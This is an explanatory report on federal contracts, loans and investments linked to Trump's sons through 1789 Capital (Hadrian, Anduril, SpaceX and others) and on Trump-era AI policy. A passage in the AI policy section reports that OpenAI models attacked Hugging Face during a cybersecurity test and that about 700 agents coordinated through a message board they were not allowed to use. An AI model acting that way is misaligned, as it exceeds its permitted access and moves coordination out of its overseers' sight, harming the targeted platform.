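Chris Power founded Hadrian in 2020 to make precision parts for weapons, ships and aircraft. Its AI-based software, Opus, runs factories where robots do much of the welding, machining, assembly and inspection. The company wants to automate 80 percent of the work and make the rest simple enough to teach in about 30 days, according to Defense One's *Navy bets $900M on automated factories to boost submarine production* (2026). Axios' *Hadrian raises $1.37B amid surging defense-production demand* (2026) reports that Hadrian works with Lockheed Martin, RTX and Anduril.

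1789 Capital first invested in Hadrian in July 2025, as Power announced on X, according to Bloomberg Law's *Malik’s 1789 Said to Back Defense, Rare-Earth Magnet Startups* (2025). Founders Fund and Lux Capital led a $260 million round that month, according to Cooley (2025), a law firm that advised Hadrian. 1789 invested again in January and August 2026. The August round raised $1.37 billion and valued Hadrian at $7.87 billion, nearly five times its January valuation. Wilson Sonsini, which also advised Hadrian, lists "major participation by 1789 Capital", but six other investors led the round.

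The two military agreements came between those rounds. On March 17, 2026, the Army hired Hadrian to set up a factory at Red River Army Depot in Texarkana, Texas, that will make parts for weapons, including small drones. The first stage is worth $39.2 million, and the whole project could reach $80 million, according to the U.S. Army's *Army accelerates advanced manufacturing with contracting award at Red River* (2026). The Army had invited proposals in January through a "commercial solutions opening", in which an agency asks companies to offer commercial products or new technology.

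The Army described this process as competitive, but HigherGov shows only one bid, so the Army had no other offer to compare with Hadrian's. That doesn't prove favoritism, since few companies build factories of this kind. The Army also planned to spend 90 days after the award refining the terms.

Three days later, the Navy announced the much larger agreement at the opening of a Hadrian factory in Cherokee, Alabama. The factory, the first of three, will make parts for Virginia-class attack submarines and Columbia-class ballistic missile submarines. The Navy is contributing $900 million from Trump's 2025 tax and spending law for one-time engineering work to set up the three factories. The U.S. Navy's *Advanced Shipbuilding 'Factory of the Future' Opens in Alabama* (2026) puts the total investment at more than $2.4 billion, including $1.5 billion in private capital.

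John Phelan, then the Navy secretary, said Hadrian's $1.5 billion "comes in first" and that the Navy's money would follow "demonstrated performance", according to Seawaves. If the contract works that way, private investors carry more of the early risk. It is unclear how much the Navy has paid.

The Navy has good reason to want these factories. It aims to buy two attack submarines and one missile submarine a year, which would take about 70 million hours of labor, and shipyards can't find enough skilled workers. The Navy had also spent roughly $9.8 billion since 2018 on expanding the submarine industry, much of it before Trump returned to office. In its announcement, however, the Navy did not explain why it chose Hadrian or say whether other companies competed.

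### The proposed $15 billion loan

*A Startup Tied to Donald Trump Jr* (Faturechi and Davis, 2026), published by ProPublica on November 24, 2026, drew on interviews and Pentagon records. It reported that the loan would be among the largest in the government's history and would pay for a dozen automated factories to produce munitions, drones and submarine parts. The loan would come from the Office of Strategic Capital, which also made the commitment to Vulcan.

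A White House official said Hadrian had approached the Pentagon with the proposal, according to Raw Story's *Alarm bells as Don Jr.-linked startup could ink massive $15 billion Pentagon* (2026). If so, the proposal started differently from Vulcan's loan, which reportedly began with a request from Peter Navarro. No one has reported that Navarro or anyone else at the White House pushed for Hadrian's loan.

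The talks are at an early stage. The office has not announced a conditional commitment, which its director would have to approve. Vulcan apparently had received no loan money a year after its commitment, so Hadrian could wait a long time to receive any.

Dewey (2026), in *As Audits and Investigations Loom, the Pentagon Negotiates a $15B Loan*, compared the proposal with the office's earlier deals:

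| Borrower | Business | Loan |
|---|---|---|
| Hadrian (proposed) | Automated factories | $15 billion |
| Wolfspeed | Semiconductor components | $1.5 billion |
| Performance Drone Works | Drones | $820 million |
| Vulcan Elements | Rare-earth magnets | $620 million |
| Phoenix Tailings | Rare-earth processing | $500 million |
| Neros | Drones | $450 million |
| MP Materials | Rare-earth mining | $150 million |

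Hadrian's loan would be nearly four times as large as the other six combined and almost twice what investors valued the company at in August. The office's $200 billion lending authority could cover a loan this large, but the office has no public record of managing one.

The Pentagon disputes the $15 billion figure. A spokesperson told ProPublica that the size under discussion was not extraordinary, because the department had agreed to other multibillion-dollar deals it had not yet announced. Outsiders can't check that comparison without the amounts of those deals.

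Hadrian did not respond to ProPublica's questions before publication. It later said the report had mischaracterized the talks and that the loan would involve a consortium of manufacturers (Faisal, 2026, *Pentagon Weighs Historic $15 Billion Loan to AI Defense Startup Hadrian*). This is partly consistent with the Pentagon documents, which describe factories built in partnership with other companies. Comparing the loan with Hadrian's valuation would be fair if Hadrian alone had to repay it, but would exaggerate the risk if several large manufacturers shared the debt.

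Alan Garten, Donald Trump Jr.'s lawyer, said his client played no role in the Pentagon's consideration of Hadrian for any contract and has no involvement in the company's operations. 1789 said it stays out of the government contracts its companies seek. *Pentagon Plots Jaw-Dropping Deal for Don Jr.-Backed Firm* (Kimmins, 2026) quoted both replies and the same denial of political influence that the Pentagon had given over Vulcan. No published evidence contradicts these statements.

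Power gave nearly half a million dollars to Republican groups in July 2026, according to campaign filings that ProPublica cited. Officials who wanted to reward a supporter would have had a reason to help Hadrian even without Trump Jr.'s involvement, although nobody has shown that the donations influenced the talks.

#### The objections to lending so much

Pentagon staff doubted that Hadrian could expand and hire quickly enough. The company had four sites in August, and a dozen new factories would quadruple that number. Its Alabama factory is not due to reach full production until 2028. Hadrian says automation reduces its need for skilled workers, but it has yet to prove this at the scale of the Navy project.

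Former defense officials also raised the problem that the Pentagon would become both a lender to Hadrian and a major customer. If Hadrian borrowed the full $15 billion at 5 percent interest, it would owe $750 million a year in interest alone, and much of its income would probably come from military work. If a rival then offered the Pentagon cheaper parts, officials would have a reason to choose Hadrian anyway, because losing the orders could leave Hadrian unable to repay. The Intellectualist's *Trump Jr.-Linked Startup Could Get $15 Billion Loan* (2026) described a similar conflict in judging future bids.

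The loan could also break the office's rules, because Congress barred the office from financing projects that have only military uses. One Pentagon document states that Hadrian's factories could shift to commercial work, which might satisfy the rule if the company had a realistic plan to do so. Dewey noted that the office had already moved toward borrowers with few commercial customers, so Hadrian would not be the first borrower to raise this issue.

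A former official familiar with the office warned that a loan this large could damage the office's credibility with the next Congress. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027 and have promised to examine awards to companies tied to the Trump family. The administration therefore has a reason to finish the deal quickly, but officials also have a reason to be careful about approving it.

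### Anduril's contracts and its Maryland plant

Anduril makes autonomous drones, headsets for soldiers and software that combines information from sensors and weapons. Its revenue more than doubled in 2025 to over $2 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Investors valued it at $61 billion in May 2026, twice its valuation in the June 2025 round, when 1789 invested.

In a letter to 1789, Raskin (2026) argued that federal money had flowed to Anduril because of Anduril's connection to 1789. His first example is a $22 billion contract to develop headsets for soldiers, which moved from Microsoft to Anduril three weeks after Trump's inauguration. But by his own account, news reports that 1789 was acquiring a stake came after the contract moved, when any investor could see that Anduril had it. The example would be stronger if 1789 had been negotiating its investment before the move, but the dates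 of those negotiations are not public.

Raskin's second example is the Army's $20 billion agreement with Anduril, made in March 2026. The U.S. Army (2026) stated that this was the most it could spend over ten years, not an amount it had committed. Like Dell's software agreement, it brings separate purchases under one set of prices and terms. It replaced more than 120 earlier procurement actions for Anduril's products, so the military was already a regular customer. The agreement could still matter a great deal to Anduril, because if the Army spent the full amount evenly, it would pay $2 billion a year, about as much as the company's total revenue in 2025.

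ABC News' $1.8 billion count of Anduril's contracts could include orders under the agreement, so adding the two figures could count some money twice.

On October 6, 2026, Trump announced Arsenal-2, an Anduril plant at Sparrows Point in Baltimore County, Maryland. It will make parts for Virginia-class submarines, and Trump said it would also build autonomous submarines. Anduril is to invest $3.7 billion and the Navy $2.9 billion. It is unclear how much of the Navy's share is already binding.

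The Navy would pay about 44 percent of the cost, compared with about 38 percent for Hadrian's three factories. Both projects address the same shortage of submarine parts, so each has a plausible military reason. In total, the Navy has promised $3.8 billion to submarine-parts projects run by companies in 1789's portfolio.

Anduril has political connections that don't depend on Trump Jr. Its founder, Palmer Luckey, is a prominent Trump donor and a major Republican fundraiser. If politics helped the company, his support is at least as plausible an explanation as 1789's small stake.

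### SpaceX's launches and its other investors

1789's investment in SpaceX grew out of Omeed Malik's connection to Musk. The two met during Trump's 2024 campaign, and 1789 later invested in SpaceX, xAI and Musk's brain-implant company, Neuralink, Reuters reported. Bloomberg Law described the chance to invest directly in SpaceX as rare and 1789's association with Trump Jr. as a big attraction. That suggests the Trump name may have helped 1789 buy the shares, but it doesn't show that the name helped SpaceX win contracts.

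In April 2025, about a month after Bloomberg reported the investment, the Space Force assigned SpaceX 28 national security launches, with an expected value of about $5.9 billion. The competition had begun under President Biden. United Launch Alliance received 19 launches worth about $5.4 billion, and Blue Origin received seven worth about $2.4 billion. SpaceX was already the country's busiest launch company, which is enough to explain its larger share without reference to Trump Jr.

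Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile defense system, could bring more federal work. It could cost hundreds of billions of dollars over 20 years. Sludge reported in June 2025 that both SpaceX and Anduril were rumored to be in line for very large contracts. 1789 has invested in both companies, so it could gain if either won the work.

SpaceX went public in June 2026. The Next Web valued Founders Fund's stake of about 3 percent at $50 billion, which implies that the company was worth roughly $1.7 trillion. At that price, $50 million of shares bought at the earlier $350 billion valuation would be worth about $240 million, before allowing for new shares issued since then. Investors realize the gain only when they sell, and rules attached to a stock market listing usually prevent large holders from selling everything at once.

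Trump Jr. is one of several people close to the administration with money in Musk's companies. The Daily Beast's *MAGA Figures Cash In Big on Elon Musk’s Space Venture* also names two who, unlike him, hold government jobs. Kelly Loeffler, who runs the Small Business Administration, disclosed an xAI investment of between $1 million and $5 million. Michael Lynch, deputy head of the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, disclosed between $500,000 and $1 million in SpaceX.

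### Whether earlier federal work answers the critics

The main reply to critics is that Anduril and SpaceX won federal work years before 1789 invested in them. This argument is strongest for SpaceX, which NASA hired in 2008 to carry cargo to the International Space Station, long before 1789 existed. Officials hoping to please Trump would also have had a far more obvious reason to favor SpaceX than his son's tiny indirect stake, because Musk was the president's wealthiest backer.

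The reply is mostly right about Anduril. Its federal contracts go back to 2019, and its headset contract predates the reports of 1789's investment, so it is hard to argue that the company owes its position to Trump Jr. But a longtime supplier can still receive special treatment on a new award. The Maryland plant needs a separate explanation, because it came 16 months after 1789 invested and the president announced it himself.

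The gains to other investors also weaken the case that officials were trying to enrich Trump Jr. through these companies. Founders Fund has invested in all three, and it put far more into Anduril's June 2025 round than 1789 probably did. Giving Anduril a contract would be a very inefficient way to send money to the president's son. Reuters found no evidence in 2025 that 1789 had received preferential treatment, but that was before most of the awards to Hadrian and Anduril described here.

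Trump Jr. has said he invests as a private citizen and holds no policy position, according to a New York Times article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). But someone familiar with 1789 told Reuters that his main job there is finding attractive investments. He can gain from policies he has no part in making, so his lack of a government job does not remove the conflict of interest.

The reply does not hold for Hadrian, which ABC News found won its first public contracts in March 2026, about eight months after 1789 first invested. An innocent explanation is possible, since Hadrian was a young company that already worked with large weapons makers and was ready to expand, and other investors led each of its funding rounds. But the Army received no competing bid, and the Navy has not explained its choice. If the proposed loan goes ahead, the Pentagon will have to justify lending billions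 of dollars to a company that had no public federal contract until 2026.

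## How much money reaches the family

Nobody has published how much the president's sons have earned from federal awards. The Financial Times, The Washington Post and ABC News have each added up what the government gave or promised to companies the sons invested in, and their totals range from $735 million to more than $6 billion. The sons' gain is probably a small fraction of any of these totals. It is hard to estimate because 1789 Capital has not disclosed the size of its stake in most companies or how its partners divide the profit.

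### Three totals that count different things

| Total | Published | Companies | Period | Promised money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $735 million | Financial Times, December 2025 | At least four in 1789's portfolio | 2025 | Apparently counted |
| $3.2 billion | The Washington Post, July 2026 | 15 that 1789 or American Ventures backed | After the sons' firms became involved | Contract options listed separately, at $3.1 billion |
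| More than $6 billion | ABC News, October 2026 | Defense companies the sons backed | After the sons' investments | Counted |

The Financial Times gave its $735 million figure in an article about the Vulcan loan, and Common Dreams summarized the article. The total almost certainly includes the $620 million loan, which would make up 84 percent of it and leave about $115 million for the other companies. The loan was still a conditional commitment at that time, so most of the $735 million had not been paid.

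The Post looked at more companies, including those backed by American Ventures, the investment firm in which both brothers have an indirect interest. In an August letter to the Pentagon's inspector general, Elizabeth Warren's Senate office (2026) attributed $2.1 billion of the Post's $3.2 billion total to SpaceX and $1 billion to Anduril. SpaceX's share is about two-thirds. The Independent's *Trump is boosting military spending* (2026) reported that the two companies together made up 97 percent of the total, which leaves roughly $100 million for the other 13 companies.

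That remainder is too small to include Vulcan's $620 million loan or Hadrian's $900 million Navy agreement, even allowing for rounding. The Post seems to have counted mainly money that agencies had already committed. Readers could easily assume that the $3.2 billion includes both deals, because the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Lawmakers call for Pentagon probe of Trump family-backed companies* (2026) described it as "contracts, investments, and loans" and discussed the Vulcan loan later in the same article.

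The Post's findings on the smaller companies are stronger evidence for the critics than its headline total. The linked companies other than SpaceX and Anduril had more than three times as many government contracts and other funding deals as before Trump's second term. But young companies often grow quickly, and the Pentagon was spending more on this kind of technology in general. Ten of the 15 companies had government business before the sons became involved. Some told the Post they barely knew the brothers.

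ABC News counted "active or promised" contracts, so its total is higher partly because it includes money that agencies have yet to commit. The count also came three months later, the day after Trump announced the Navy's $2.9 billion for Anduril's Maryland plant. With the $1.8 billion ABC found in Anduril's other contracts, that company's total is $4.7 billion. Vulcan's loan and Hadrian's two military agreements would bring the total to about $6.3 billion. If ABC counted all of these, it must have left out the $2.1 billion the Post found for SpaceX, since the total would otherwise exceed $8 billion.

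Much of the increase from $735 million to $6 billion in ten months comes from including more companies and counting promises differently, so the three totals do not show that awards grew by that much.

### How an award becomes income

In *The Last Heist* on Substack, Wendy described a still larger total as "$8.9 Billion in Taxpayer Money to Trump Sons". She attributed the figure to a June 2026 New York Times article about fourteen companies tied to the family. But the government awards this money to the companies, not to the sons.

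A company has to spend most of what it receives on doing the work. If the Air Force pays a rocket company $5 million to develop an engine, the money goes to engineers, materials and tests. The shareholders own whatever profit remains, but young companies usually reinvest it. A loan is even less like income, because the company has to pay it back.

If 1789 owned about 0.014 percent of SpaceX, its proportional share of the $2.1 billion would be roughly $300,000 before subtracting SpaceX's costs. Donald Trump Jr. would have a claim on only part of that.

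Investors and advisers can still gain from an award in several ways:

- The award may persuade other investors to pay more for the company's shares. Existing shareholders then own something more valuable, but they have no new cash.
- The company may list on a stock exchange or sell itself to a larger one, which lets shareholders turn that gain into cash.
- When a venture fund sells at a profit, the firm that manages it usually keeps about a fifth. This is carried interest, and the partners divide it among themselves.
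- The firm also charges its investors a yearly management fee, often about 2 percent. At that rate, $1 billion of investors' money would bring in $20 million a year, even if none of the companies won an award.
- A company may give shares to an adviser, who then gains directly if the price rises.

Trump Jr. can benefit in all of these ways. Eric Trump's known defense interests run mostly through American Ventures and its parent, Dominari.

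### Inside 1789 Capital

1789 Capital's team page lists three founders, Omeed Malik, Christopher Buskirk and Rebekah Mercer, and six partners, including Trump Jr. The firm does not name its investors. Two people familiar with the firm told Reuters that it accepts foreign money, including from governments' investment funds, if the country is "pro-American."

The firm grew from $150 million to more than $3 billion through both new money and rising valuations. Law Street Media's *1789 Capital Raises $861 Million for MAGA Investments* reported that the firm quickly raised more than $861 million from a handful of investors after Trump returned to office. Trump Jr.'s name could therefore have made the partners richer by attracting investors who pay fees, whether or not it influenced any Pentagon official.

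He does not sit on the committee that chooses 1789's venture investments, although Reuters reported that he led its investment in Happy Dad, a hard seltzer company. He is to sit on the investment committee of the $1.2 billion real estate fund that the firm closed in August 2026, according to HedgeCo.Net's *1789 Capital Closes $1.2 Billion Sun Belt Real Estate Development Fund* (2026). The fund plans to build housing and factories and to prepare land with electricity for data centers. He may therefore have the most direct say over investments at 1789 in a fund that profits from the AI building boom without needing a defense contract.

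1789's main venture fund had returned roughly 200 percent by June 30, 2026, so each $1 million invested had become about $3 million. Raskin called this ten times the average for venture firms founded in the same year and attributed it to "insider political influence and thoroughgoing corruption."

The return on 1789's fund doesn't show how much of the gain came from defense companies, and nobody outside the firm can work that out without a list of the fund's stakes. Some of the return probably came from Polymarket, a betting site that Raskin says rose in value from $300 million to $15 billion after 1789 invested. Polymarket is not a defense contractor, but it did benefit from government decisions. The Justice Department closed an investigation into the site in July 2025, and regulators then cleared the way for it to reopen in the United States. Reuters could not determine whether 1789's involvement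 affected either decision.

In August, Raskin asked 1789 for a list of all its investments and its records of contacts with federal officials. The firm refused, according to Turner (2026) in *1789 Capital Rejects Jamie Raskin Inquiry on Donald Trump Jr*. Two months later, Malik said the firm had "absolutely nothing to hide" and would be happy to comply with investigators' requests, Lotz (2026) reported in *Trump Jr. denies corruption allegations against venture capital firm*. He limited the offer to "legitimate oversight" and did not define the term when asked.

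Trump Jr. told the same conference that he could see why people perceived corruption, but added, "It doesn't make it so." He also said members of other political families had done similar or worse things with less business experience.

### An illustration with a venture fund

The following numbers are an illustration, because 1789 has not disclosed the size of its stake in Vulcan.

Suppose a venture fund owns 5 percent of a company worth $310 million, so its stake is worth $15.5 million. The government then promises the company a large loan. Investors conclude that the company can now build its factory, and its value rises tenfold to $3.1 billion. If the company has issued no new shares, the fund's stake is now worth $155 million, a gain of $139.5 million.

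If the fund sells at that price, its investors keep four-fifths of the gain, or $111.6 million. The partners share the remaining fifth, $27.9 million, as carried interest. Split equally among 1789's nine founders and partners, that would be $3.1 million each. Founders normally take more than partners who join later, so Trump Jr.'s share could be smaller, although he may have negotiated a better deal because of his name. Any of his own money in the fund would add to that.

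The result depends heavily on the size of the stake. If the stake were 1 percent instead of 5, the carried interest would be about $5.6 million, or $620,000 each.

The example resembles Vulcan in two respects. *Warren, Lawmakers Slam White House After Reports of “Egregious Corruption”* (2026), from Elizabeth Warren's Senate office, said that the $620 million loan was twice the company's valuation, which implies a value of $310 million, and that estimates of its value then grew tenfold. Raskin said that Vulcan was worth about $200 million when 1789 invested and had reached $2 billion within a year.

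Raskin called the increase a 900 percent return for early investors, but that is correct only if the whole rise in value belonged to the existing shares. Vulcan also planned to raise $550 million from private investors, who would normally receive new shares. If the $2 billion valuation includes that money, the existing shares were worth about $1.45 billion, or roughly seven times the earlier value instead of ten. The shares promised to the Commerce Department and the Pentagon's warrants would reduce the early investors' gain a little further.

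The partners may also have to wait years for their money. Vulcan is still private, so 1789 would have to find a buyer for its stake or wait for a listing. Many funds return their investors' original money before paying carried interest, which losses on other companies can reduce. Among 1789's earlier investments, Raskin lists PublicSquare, an online marketplace for conservatives that lost 97 percent of its value, and GrabAGun, a gun seller that lost 75 percent.

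### Shares held directly

When a company names one of Trump's sons as an adviser and gives him a stake, the grant involves no fund investors or other partners. Such companies range from cryptocurrency ventures to federal contractors, according to Fortune (2026).

The clearest example is Trump Jr.'s 200,000 shares in Unusual Machines, the drone parts maker he advises. If he still has all of them, each $1 rise in the share price adds $200,000 to his wealth. A $15.50 rise would add $3.1 million, as much as an equal share of the carried interest in the illustration, where the fund had to gain $139.5 million.

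A company's stock price can also move before the government awards it anything. In May 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that the administration was in talks to fund American drone companies, including Unusual Machines. The company's stock rose more than 50 percent, according to Warren's office. If the shares had started at $10, that would have added $1 million to the value of Donald Trump Jr.'s grant. Because Unusual Machines is publicly traded, he could sell his shares much sooner than 1789 could sell its stake in Vulcan, unless the grant's terms or insider-trading rules prevented it.

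Because of this difference, the size of an award is a poor measure of how much a son gains. He could make more from a modest order to a small listed company that pays him in shares than from a billion-dollar contract with a very large company in which his fund owns a tiny stake.

### The smaller portfolio companies

Several other companies in 1789's portfolio have won federal contracts, some from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's more experimental projects. The August letter from Elizabeth Warren's Senate office lists these awards.

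| Company | Product | Largest award listed | Date | Federal contracts before 1789 invested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsiQuantum | Quantum computing chips | $125 million from DARPA | July 2026 | Yes, since 2022 |
| Cerebras | AI chips | $45 million from DARPA, with a partner | April 2025 | Unclear |
| Firehawk Aerospace | Rocket engines | $4.9 million from the Air Force | August 2025 | Unclear |
| Aeon Industrial | Missiles and autonomous targeting | $250,800 from the Army | April 2025 | Unclear |

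The letter gives the date of 1789's investment for only one of the four companies, PsiQuantum. The company had worked with the Air Force's research laboratory since October 2022, under President Biden. It won a further $10.8 million contract in April 2025, and 1789 invested that September. In June, Warren's office had cited the $10.8 million contract as an award to a company that 1789 backed, without mentioning that 1789 invested five months after the award.

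PsiQuantum's later awards were much larger. The Commerce Department took a $100 million stake in the company in 2026, and a $125 million agreement with DARPA in July was PsiQuantum's biggest government contract so far. The company's earlier work for the Air Force shows that officials had reasons to value its technology before 1789 Capital was involved, but does not explain why the sums grew so much.

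For the other three, judging the awards' connection to Trump Jr. requires knowing when 1789 invested. If the firm bought into Cerebras or Aeon after April 2025, it invested in a company that already had Pentagon contracts, as many venture firms do.

The letter is also unreliable on some details. It dates the Vulcan loan commitment to August 2025, three months too early, and repeats the claim that Foundation has $24 million in contracts, which federal spending records do not appear to support.

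### Income from outside defense

The most extensive list of the family's interests comes from Democracy Defenders Fund, an advocacy group that wants Congress to tighten the ethics rules. Its November 2026 report, *The Family Legacy*, covers Vulcan, Hadrian, Firehawk, Anduril, Powerus, Foundation and Unusual Machines, as well as cryptocurrency, the first lady's documentary and the investment firm of Jared Kushner, the president's son-in-law. The group's announcement, *New DDF Report Maps Trump Family's Potential Conflicts of Interest* (2026), presents these interests as potential conflicts, so a listing is not evidence that a family member has received money from an award.

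The report's table of contents has no separate entry for SpaceX, which supplied two-thirds of the Post's $3.2 billion, but it has one for Foundation, whose known federal contracts are tiny by comparison. That makes sense for a catalog of family ties, since Eric Trump advises Foundation while 1789 owns very little of SpaceX. But adding up the awards to every company on such a list would be a very poor way to estimate the family's income.

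Cryptocurrency has probably earned the family far more than defense. The Independent reported that the president made more than $1 billion from the family's cryptocurrency ventures in 2025, according to his financial disclosures. Reuters reported that when a bitcoin company linked to both sons began trading in September 2025, their stake was briefly worth more than $1.5 billion. The $3.1 million share in the illustration would be about 0.2 percent of that stake. Even if Trump Jr. actually earned several times $3.1 million from defense investments, the amount would still be small by comparison.

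### Eric Trump's new venture firm

Eric Trump may soon have a more direct way to profit from defense companies. *New Eric Trump venture boasts access to government stakeholders* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he co-founded Perigon Capital Partners, a venture firm that plans to invest in technology, defense and energy. Raw Story's *Ethics alarms blare as Eric Trump's new fund sells 'direct access'* (2026) reported on December 4 that the Miami firm is seeking nearly $200 million and advertises "direct access" to government officials in pitch documents that The New York Times obtained.

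At the customary rates, a $200 million fund would pay its managers about $4 million a year in fees. If the fund doubled its investors' money, the managers would also share about $40 million in carried interest. As a founder, Eric Trump could earn more from a gain at Perigon than his brother would from an equal gain at 1789.

In the summer of 2026, the Trump Organization described both brothers as "passive, minority investors" in defense companies. Eric Trump's role at Perigon will be harder to describe as passive. The promise of access in Perigon's sales pitch suggests that the firm expects investors to pay for a connection to the government, whether or not any official acts on it. The promise may be only a boast, and no award to a Perigon company has been reported.

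## The White House's AI policy in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration's AI policy is light-touch in that it prefers few binding rules, but the administration has intervened forcefully against individual companies, especially Anthropic.

| Date | Measure | Main effect | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Order on removing barriers to AI | Undoes Biden's AI policies | Federal agencies |
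| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Recommends fewer rules and faster construction | Nobody directly |
| December 2025 | Order against state AI laws | Sends federal lawyers to challenge them | Federal agencies |
| June 2026 | Order on frontier-model security | Invites developers to give the government early access | Federal agencies; developers can decline |
| September 2026 | Order on the term "super intelligence" | Changes the words officials use | Federal agencies |
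| September 2026 | Accord with AI companies | Promises internal controls and outside audits | Nobody legally |
| October 2026 | Super Intelligence Force | Coordinates federal work on AI | Unclear |

### Removing federal rules

Trump revoked President Biden's main AI order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Biden's order had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Three days later Trump signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which directed agencies to find and undo what they had done under Biden's order and called for a new national AI plan.

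The White House published that plan, *America's AI Action Plan*, in July 2025. It has more than 90 recommendations, including faster permits for data centers and a review of federal rules that slow AI down. It also advises agencies to consider a state's AI rules when deciding where to spend AI-related money. It calls for testing advanced models for national security risks, but its recommendations are tasks for agencies and give developers no duties.

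In the same month, Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* lists among his earlier AI orders. The order tells agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and free of ideological bias. It affects only developers that want to sell to the government, but the administration was still willing to set conditions on model output in its most deregulatory year.

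### The campaign against state laws

With few federal AI rules left, the administration turned its attention to state laws. Republicans in Congress had tried to impose a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99-1 to remove it from the president's tax and spending bill.

Trump then tried to do part of this through an executive order he signed in December 2025. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. It directed the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome, and states with those laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order also called for officials to draft a federal law that would override state rules, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety.

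A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. Congress has to override it or a court has to strike it down. The Justice Department has therefore joined a lawsuit that Musk's xAI brought against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The law addresses unfair treatment by automated systems, such as software that employers use to screen job applicants.

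Congress has not passed the federal law that Trump asked for. The White House sent Congress recommendations in March 2026. Pillsbury reported that in early June, lawmakers from both parties released a discussion draft that would create a federal framework and temporarily override certain state laws. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that by the end of September, Congress was at an impasse and Trump still opposed federal legislation on AI safety. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals from an earlier House task force.

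### The June 2026 order on powerful models

The administration took its first real step toward checking advanced models on June 2, 2026, when Trump signed a scaled-back executive order after an argument over how long the checks should take. He had planned to sign an earlier version in front of technology executives on May 21 but canceled the event. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, adding that he did not want to get in the way of that lead, PBS reported. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

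The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days to review a model, and some in the industry wanted to cut that to 14. The signed order allows up to 30. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) compared the two texts and found only one other notable difference, a consulting role for the Commerce Secretary. The industry's objections therefore seem mainly to have shortened the review, with little effect on its design.

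The order gave the Treasury Department 60 days to work with the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency on a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The three agencies also set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A company with a covered model can let the government examine it for up to 30 days before giving it to trusted partners, such as a power company that needs to find and fix unknown flaws in its power stations' software before criminals exploit them.

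The company can also refuse. The order does not require developers to get a license or other permission to release a model. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, presented the order as a sharp change of policy. The administration's attitude did change, since Trump's earlier AI orders had mostly dealt with deregulation and state laws, according to Taft. But the new order constrained developers less than the Biden order Trump revoked, which had made reporting compulsory.

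The law firm DWT (2026) pointed out that because the designation process can be classified, officials could widen or narrow the review without telling the public. A company might not know why its model was covered when a rival's was not.

Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days, and suggested that the voluntary system could become the basis for stronger federal oversight. Developers also had a reason to cooperate because the government had other ways to pressure AI companies.

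### Anthropic and the complaints of June 2026

Anthropic had already faced that pressure. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation that can stop military contractors from using a supplier's products. Anthropic sued. The government also temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026).

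By late June, executives at other leading AI companies were complaining too. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) described export controls on Anthropic, which may be the same measure as the temporary ban, and a government-managed launch of OpenAI's latest model. Executives told Politico that this case-by-case approach did more damage than anything the Biden administration had proposed. Technology billionaires had donated heavily to Trump's campaign because they expected him to leave AI alone, but the industry was now asking for formal rules.

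These executives were unnamed and had an interest in the outcome, since companies usually prefer rules they can help write. But they were asking for rules that much of their industry had paid to avoid, which makes their complaint more credible. A company could plan its launch around a written rule, such as a 30-day wait for every model above a certain score. If officials decide each case separately, a company may find out that it can't sell a model abroad only after spending a fortune on it.

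Case-by-case intervention also gives the president and his aides more personal power than a written rule would. A company that depends on their goodwill has a reason to stay friendly with them, regardless of how good its product is.

### The posts of September 14

The September dispute began with a series of break-ins. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, found that about 700 AI agents had joined the attack and coordinated through a message board they were not supposed to have.

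In a 3,800-word essay on September 12, Amodei called for a slowdown, citing the attack and AI's growing ability to build its own successors. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over "the entire internet" and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that weekend that slowing down would be worth the drawbacks. He said competitive pressure should not justify recklessness and asked the government to help with international coordination. ABC News reported that Musk also wanted more government oversight.

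Trump answered on Monday, September 14, in a series of posts. He called the idea of AI taking over the world or destroying humanity "a HOAX" and compared it to climate change, which he also considers a hoax. He wrote that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers and that only China was happy about it. The same day he phoned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who was recording a podcast. Huang put him on speaker, and they agreed that people were too alarmed about AI.

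Trump has given three main reasons for opposing limits. He has been most consistent about China, having already cited the American lead as his reason for not signing the May draft. At the end of September he described the race as one with a winner, a loser and no "second place." Slowing down alone could cost the United States its lead, which is why Altman asked for international coordination. Trump took a small step in that direction in late September, when the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. But he played down further cooperation, asking, "Why would I want to do anything?"

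His second reason is economic growth. In late August he warned Americans who opposed data centers that they would have only themselves to blame "if we kill the Golden Goose", according to Axios' *Let data reign*. His argument has some basis, because spending on data centers has sped up the economy and lifted the stock market. But in an Annenberg survey cited by Axios, 61 percent of Americans, including 54 percent of Republicans, opposed a new data center in their community. Trump defended data centers nine weeks before the midterm elections, while many Republicans in close races were moving away from his position.

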